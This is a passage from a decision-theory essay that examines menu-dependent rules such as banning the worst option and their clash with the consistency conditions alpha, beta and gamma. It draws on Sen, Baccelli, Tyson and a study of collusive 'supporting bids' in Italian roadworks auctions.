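Other filters can also be described by thresholds if the threshold may depend on the menu. The threshold is the second-lowest available score under a ban on the worst option, and the second-highest under a rule that keeps the top two. With the fallback, the threshold is 55 or the best available score, whichever is lower.

The economist Christopher Tyson studied such thresholds in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005). He attributes them to people noticing fewer of their own preferences as menus become more complex. In one of his examples, options w, x, y and z are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. From all four, the person accepts x, y and z, but if w is removed, she accepts only z. She prefers z to x in both cases but notices this only in the smaller menu. Alpha fails because removing w makes x unacceptable.

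One of Tyson's results concerns filters on a finite set of options that satisfy beta-plus, the stronger form of beta, and whose choices from pairs contain no cycles. These are exactly the filters with a threshold that, whenever options are added, either rises above everything in the old menu or doesn't rise at all. (No two options may have the same score.)

A ban on the worst option fails alpha but meets this condition, because adding options to a set of two or more never raises the second-lowest score. Keeping the top two does not meet it, because when c joins d and e, the threshold rises from 30 to 45, which excludes e but not d. Barberà and colleagues cite an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) in which the level people would settle for rose with the number of options. If that level rises above only some of the previously acceptable options, beta fails in the same way.

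With the fallback, the threshold for d and e is 45, and adding c raises it to 55, above both. It can't rise further, and it falls only when no remaining option reaches 55. It then falls just far enough to admit the best remaining option, which is why alpha holds as well.

### Fixing the menu in advance

The last repair keeps the original rule, but the manufacturer applies it only once, to everyone who has bid by a set deadline. With all five suppliers bidding, it forbids e and buys from d for 90, as before. Alpha, beta and gamma are conditions on how choices from different menus relate, so they don't apply when there is only one menu.

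Tyson quotes Hans Herzberger's objection to this kind of consistency, which is that a theory of rationality should guard against "gerrymandered satisfaction of its requirements", where a rule passes only because of gaps in the set of menus it covers. The original rule would still have forbidden d if e had not bid. Fixing the list only ensures that the manufacturer never has to act on that prohibition.

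The verdict on each supplier must also stay the same when the list changes. If e withdraws after the deadline, the manufacturer must still permit d instead of reapplying the rule to the remaining four. In effect, the closed list becomes the reference population, and a supplier passes if it scored higher than e. Alpha and beta then hold for every menu drawn from the list, but if everyone except e withdraws, the rule permits nothing unless it has a fallback.

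Fixing the menu also requires knowing what is on it. Barberà and colleagues make this point about people who want an option from, for example, the top fifth of those available. An employer may know what kinds of applicants a given wage attracts before reading their files, and that is enough to set such a standard. Simon's house seller has no list of the offers to come and must accept or reject each one before seeing the next.

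A deadline doesn't prevent anyone from padding the list beforehand. A sixth supplier with a score of 10 could bid just before the deadline and make e permissible, and the manufacturer would then buy from e for 80.

If the menu will keep changing, the manufacturer could instead choose a plan in advance that names a supplier for each possible set of bidders. Simon considered a strategy for a whole sequence of choices and warned that finding the best one would quickly become too much for anyone to calculate. Five suppliers can form 26 menus of two or more, and there are about 310 billion plans for choosing one supplier from each.

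The original rule forbids only the worst plan on this menu. If switching to a cleaner supplier always raises a plan's rank, the worst plan is to buy from the dirtiest bidder every time. That is also the cheapest plan, so the rule excludes the one the manufacturer prefers. But the manufacturer can comply by choosing a cleaner supplier from just one of the 26 menus and buying from the dirtiest bidder in the other 25.

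## Whether a forbidden set that changes with the menu is a fault

Each of these repairs loses an advantage of the original rule, so it matters whether that rule was faulty. A ban on the worst option fails alpha, but that is a fault only if the ban ought to satisfy alpha.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that conditions of this kind have no authority by themselves, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In his examples, somebody violates alpha by choosing y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}, yet has a sensible reason for both choices.

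### Courtesy, information and refusal

Some reasons for a forbidden set to change with the menu come from courtesy. A guest leaves the only apple in the basket, but takes one if there are two. Someone who avoids the largest piece of cake has a similar reason.

In other cases the menu carries information. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same either way, but she has learned something about her host from the longer menu.

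Sen also describes people who care about what they are turning down. A person who fasts when there is plenty of food may eat when there is only a little, because going without is hardly a fast if one could not have eaten well. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) compares this with Sen's example of a liberal reader in an authoritarian state, who might read the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but read nothing when the official paper is the only one.

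In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) separate courtesy from information by asking whether one can state the agent's criterion without mentioning the menu. This is possible for "Avoid the company of drug users", where the menu merely helps the agent apply the criterion, but not for "Don't take the last apple". "Never choose the worst option" also depends on the menu, so it has the same form as a rule of courtesy, though not necessarily the same justification.

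### Were the options described fully?

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replied that Sen's examples look inconsistent only because the descriptions of the options omit features crucial to the choice. An 80-gram piece of cake is the largest on one plate and the next-to-largest on another. If the descriptions include this, the guest takes the next-to-largest piece both times. Neumann would include the facts an agent needs to apply her rule, but not the result of applying it. A description could therefore include "the largest piece" but not "the rude choice".

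Alpha can't fail if every description includes the whole menu, because no option then appears in two menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose, less drastically, that buying from b when c has bid and buying from b when c has not should count as different options only if they differ in a feature that matters to the agent. Choices that violate alpha under the old descriptions may satisfy it under the new ones. But a theorist has to know what the agent cares about to write the new descriptions, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescription reinforces Sen's argument.

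Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that redescription rescues alpha too easily. Neither of the guest's redescribed menus contains the other, so alpha holds only because there is nothing to test. This objection seems too strong for Neumann's version, where the menu {next-to-largest, largest} is contained in {smallest, next-to-largest, largest} and the guest makes the same choice from both. Baccelli had earlier counted this as a real test that alpha passes.

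To try the same method on the ban on the worst, we can describe each supplier by its price and its place from the bottom. When only a and b bid, the manufacturer can buy from the second-dirtiest at 100 or the dirtiest at 80. When c joins, the options are the third-dirtiest at 100, the second-dirtiest at 80 and the dirtiest at 90. No option appears in both menus, so alpha does not apply.

Alpha still applies when a cleaner supplier joins, because no existing supplier's place from the bottom changes. The ban satisfies alpha here, since it forbids the same dirtiest supplier before and after. But it would have done so under the old descriptions too, because adding a cleaner supplier to two or more never caused a failure. The redescription preserves alpha by exempting the one change that did cause failures, the arrival or departure of a dirtier supplier.

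Philosophers have proposed principles for when such an exemption is legitimate. Baccelli and Mongin discuss one from John Broome, which treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Buying from b puts 5 tonnes of pollutant into the air whether or not c has bid. A manufacturer that cares only about emissions and price has no reason to prefer either purchase, so Broome's principle doesn't allow them to be described as different outcomes.

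Another objection, which Baccelli and Mongin take from James Dreier, is that an unusual preference might make sense of someone's choices without being their actual preference. The manufacturer might conceivably care about never buying from the dirtiest bidder, whatever that bidder emits. That preference would justify the new descriptions only if the manufacturer actually had it.

#### Changing alpha instead

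Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options alone and make the consistency conditions depend on the norm. Baccelli and Mongin restate alpha in these terms:

If F(S) ⊆ F(T), and the agent chooses y from T, and y ∈ F(S), then the agent chooses y from S.

The revised condition compares what the norm permits in each menu, not the full menus. Anyone who maximises a strict second objective satisfies it, whatever the filter, because the best option in F(T) is still the best in any part of F(T) that contains it. The condition therefore tests whether the agent maximises consistently after filtering, and it can't show that the filter is faulty.

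Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that Bossert and Suzumura assume an agent who never breaks the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one in five years might take the last mango even though it's rude. This is a fair objection to a theory of manners, but it doesn't apply to a hard constraint.

### Two claims in Sen's argument

Baccelli finds a negative and a positive claim in Sen's article. The negative claim is that every formal condition of consistency has exceptions. The positive claim is that such a condition is compelling only given assumptions about what the agent prefers. Baccelli thinks a close look at the examples weakens the negative claim and strengthens the positive one.

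Against the negative claim, Baccelli argues that alpha tends to hold again once we identify what the agent is choosing between. The person who fasts cares about which menu she has. She would choose a menu with plenty of food over one with little, and that choice between menus satisfies alpha. The cake-eater always chooses the same thing, the second-largest piece. The person who learned about the cocaine would now refuse even an invitation that offered only tea, so she violates alpha only if she sees the shorter menu first. A choice function gives one answer for each menu, whatever order the menus arrive in, so Baccelli thinks we should define it after she has learned all she can from the menus.

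To support the positive claim, he imagines that each of these people has a twin with the same choices and initial beliefs but no concern for courtesy, company or the meaning of a fast. The twin's choices would be incoherent. Since each person and their twin differ only in their preferences, preferences must help determine whether choices are coherent. They also help determine which options count as the same.

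Baccelli's verdict permits using alpha as a test, provided that one first says what the agent is trying to achieve. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, also accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons to invoke consistency conditions, although he thinks any defence of them must refer to something beyond the choices.

An outsider who sees the manufacturer switch from a to b therefore can't tell whether its purchases are incoherent or the description "supplier b" leaves out something it cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that an observer can ever rule out the second possibility, because an agent may always have some further concern.

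### Which defences fit a ban on the worst

If the agent's reasons determine whether a failure of alpha matters, anyone defending the ban has to explain what changes about b when c bids. Sen's examples suggest several answers, but most fit the ban badly.

Courtesy gives a guest a reason to leave an option because somebody else can then have it. Baccelli points out that if the host has already had some fruit, the guest can take the only apple without being rude, and the violation of alpha disappears. Nobody benefits from being left the dirtiest supplier, since c still emits its 9 tonnes if another firm buys from it. Courtesy therefore supports a ban on the worst option only in cases like the cake, where the forbidden option is the one other people most want.

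Information better explains why c's bid could make b acceptable. If c would also emit a lot to fill the order, the work may be unusually dirty and b's 5 tonnes a respectable result. But the manufacturer still knows this after c withdraws. If c's bid made b acceptable, b should stay acceptable, just as the diner should still trust the kitchen after the frog legs sell out. The ban instead forbids b again. The manufacturer also learns much less from c's bid if b arranged it.

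In the examples of the fast and the newspaper, the choice has meaning because the alternative, a good meal or a free press, is attractive. A buyer might value having refused something, as the person who fasts does, but refusing supplier c is no sacrifice because c is dirtier and more expensive than b.

A more general defence is that the ethics of an act often depends on what else the agent could have done. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss an example from Luce and Raiffa in which an arbitrator considers how far each of two parties falls short of the best it could have got. Here is a simplified version, in which the arbitrator makes the larger of the two shortfalls as small as possible.

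| Settlement | First party gets | Second party gets | Larger shortfall, all three available | Larger shortfall without e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| t | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| e | 10 | 0 | 7 | – |

The arbitrator chooses s when all three settlements are available, but t when e is unavailable. This violates alpha, but the violation is understandable because the first party can complain about missing out on 10 only if 10 was possible.

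But the comparison is with the best that each party could have had, so a new settlement that was worse for both parties than all the others would leave every existing shortfall unchanged, and the arbitrator would never choose it. Under a ban on the worst option, adding an option c that is worse than b can make b permitted. The idea that an agent should have done better if it could supports forbidding b when a better option a is available, but it doesn't support permitting b because c is available too.

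Two other defences do fit the ban. First, if the dirtiest bidder always loses, each supplier has a reason to be cleaner than at least one rival, even if the buyer doesn't know how clean suppliers can get. Supplier b then qualifies by being cleaner than c. Second, an agent may be able to rank options without knowing what level is acceptable, and may treat last place as a rough warning sign. A fixed threshold would be a better warning once the agent knew where to set it. Both defences assume that the options are on the menu for reasons unrelated to the rule.

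### Adding options on purpose

Someone often has a reason to change the menu. As in the harm example, adding one worse option lets the agent choose the option that a ban on the worst had forbidden.

Other rules are harder to defeat by adding lower-ranked options. Suppose there are 50 options with a strict and complete ranking, and someone wants to make them all permissible this way.

| Rule | Additions needed |
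|---|---|
| Exclude the worst | 1 |
| Exclude the lowest k | k |
| Exclude the bottom tenth, rounded down | 5 |
| Exclude the bottom half, rounded down | 49 |
| Permit only the best, or keep the top k for k below 50 | no number is enough |

Adding five options, for example, brings the menu to 55, and the bottom tenth is then exactly those five. With four, the rule would still forbid one of the original options. Adding worse options can't defeat a fixed limit either.

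The agent may be the one who adds the option. In the harm example, adding d raises the agent's welfare from 7 to 10, so the agent would give up to 3 units to have d on the menu. Someone who fasts has an understandable reason to want more food on offer, but an agent whose constraint is supposed to limit harm has no comparable reason to want a more harmful option on offer, except as a loophole.

One could require every option to be genuine, but this is difficult to enforce, as Italy's public works auctions show.

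#### Supporting bids in Italian auctions

Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, studied auctions in which firms bid for roadworks by offering a discount on a published maximum price. To avoid bids that were too good to be true, the authorities did not simply accept the highest discount. They followed these steps:

1. Set aside the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of the discounts, and average the rest.
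2. Among the discounts not set aside, average those above the first average.
3. Award the contract to the highest discount below this second average.

Suppose 50 firms offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. The authority sets aside the top five and the bottom five, and the remaining discounts average 25.5%. Those from 26% to 45% average 35.5%, so the firm that offered 35% wins. If the highest discount won, the firm that offered 50% would win.

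Conley and Decarolis show that when each firm controls one bid, the only equilibrium is for everyone to offer no discount and for a lottery to decide the winner. With 50 firms and a maximum price of €300,000, each bid then brings in €6,000 on average. A firm that secretly controls seven of the bids can raise its expected revenue from €42,000 to almost €300,000 by offering a tiny discount with one and larger discounts with the other six. The authority sets aside five of the larger discounts, so the firm needs the sixth to raise the second average above the tiny discount, which then wins.

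The law allowed each firm only one bid, so anyone who wanted more had to set up shell companies or find partners. In 2008, a court in Turin ruled that eight cartels with 95 member firms had rigged the city's roadworks auctions. Conley and Decarolis analysed 276 of these auctions, held between 2000 and 2003. The cartels had won 184 of them. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls. Bidders used the term "supporting bids" for offers that were too extreme to win but could help a connected firm. In one auction with 56 bidders, most discounts were close to 18%, but nine were far higher, and several of those came from the winning cartel.

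Conley and Decarolis designed statistical tests to check whether the firms in a group entered the same auctions, and moved the averages, more than comparable firms did. The tests detected seven of the eight cartels. Members of the eighth had rarely coordinated their bids, and the court gave them lighter penalties. The researchers then applied the tests to 802 auctions in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010, and estimated that coordinated groups had affected at least 30% of them.

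The comparison with a ban on the worst is imperfect. The rule set bids aside by rank but calculated the cut-off from the size of the remaining bids, and the cartels sometimes wanted to lower the cut-off instead of raising it. The cartels also competed with one another, so none could be sure that its supporting bids would work. Under a ban on the worst, a single lower-ranked option is certain to protect the options above it, however much worse it is, unless someone removes it.

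Conley and Decarolis argue that the manipulation probably saved the authorities a good deal of money, because honest bidders would have offered no discount, while the average winning discount in the 802 auctions was 13%. Firms outside the groups won less often and at worse prices. The auctions are still good evidence that people will supply options they don't expect anyone to choose when a rule rewards this, and that banning multiple bids may not stop them. The court couldn't establish which firms were shells, because it would have had to show that a firm would not exist without this type of auction.

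### Menu effects in people who follow no rule

A third option can also influence people who are not following any ban, as the decoy and compromise effects show. A shopper who switches from one product to another when a shop adds a third may behave just like someone who refuses the worst product, so we can't infer a deliberate rule from the switch alone.

Further choices can help to distinguish a ban on the worst from a decoy effect. Under the ban, every option that ranks below both products has the same effect, whichever product it resembles, whereas a decoy's effect depends on which product it makes look better. As shown earlier, adding options under the ban can also reverse the choice between the two products in only one direction. If one decoy moves shoppers towards x and another moves them towards y, a single ban on the worst can't explain both.

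One could also show the shopper both menus and ask whether she stands by both choices. If she followed the ban deliberately, she can explain why the third product mattered, but if a decoy merely influenced her, she may want to change one of her choices. Evidence that decoys work therefore doesn't support the ban, because it doesn't show that people would endorse their choices on reflection. It isn't evidence against the ban either, since a person can adopt a rule for reasons unrelated to decoys.

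### Making the choice in stages

Another argument for alpha relies on a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism. Applied to decision trees, which show a problem as a series of branching choices, the principle implies that splitting a problem into stages should not change which outcome is chosen if the same outcomes are available. Baccelli and Mongin note that Peter Hammond defended the principle in 1988 and Mark Machina rejected it in 1990.

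To see how this leads to alpha, suppose an agent chooses x from a menu T, and let S be a smaller menu within T that contains x. Suppose the agent now chooses in two stages, first deciding whether to take something outside S or continue to S, and then, if it continues, choosing from S. If splitting the choice this way doesn't change the outcome, the agent continues and chooses x from S. If it also chooses from S as it would have if S had been the whole menu from the start, then it chooses x whenever S is the menu, which is what alpha requires of final choices.

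A ban on the worst option can go wrong by making the outcome depend on whether the same options are offered all at once or in stages. In the harm example, the agent takes a when a, b and d are all available at once. Suppose it must instead decide first whether to take d, and can choose between a and b only after declining. The ban forbids a at the second stage, so declining d leads to b. An agent that looks ahead therefore treats the first stage as a choice between d and b. It declines d and ends up with b, so the harm is 3 instead of 8.

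The agent also ends up with b if it first decides whether to take a, or first decides whether to take b. In general, an agent that looks ahead always ends up with the option the constraint ranks highest if every decision is between two branches and each option appears once. At each decision, the ban removes the lower-ranked of the two outcomes the branches lead to, so the highest-ranked option is never removed. A manufacturer that compares 50 bids two at a time will therefore buy from the cleanest supplier, whatever the price, but if it considers them all at once, it can buy from any supplier except the dirtiest. Whoever decides how to stage the choice can therefore influence the outcome without adding or removing options.

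One reply is that options the agent has already declined can still matter. After declining d, the agent could remember d and still treat it as the worst option. The ban would then permit a at the second stage, so the agent would end up with a whether it considered the options in stages or all at once. But it would have to treat the same two remaining options differently depending on the past, taking a if it had declined d and b if d had never been available.

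Whether that is reasonable depends on the rule's purpose. Suppose a guest passes up a 100-gram piece of cake and someone else takes it, leaving pieces of 80 and 60 grams. If courtesy only requires her to have left the largest piece, she has done so and can now take the 80-gram one. If it requires her to leave the larger of the remaining pieces for the next guest, she should take the 60-gram one. For a rule about harm, it is hard to see why having declined d should matter, because a causes the same harm whether or not d was ever available.

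Remembering past options also takes some record-keeping, as with the two purchasing offices. It makes the ban easier to evade too, because an added option no longer has to stay on the menu until the agent chooses. Someone could offer d once and withdraw it, and a would remain permissible as long as the agent counted d among its past options.
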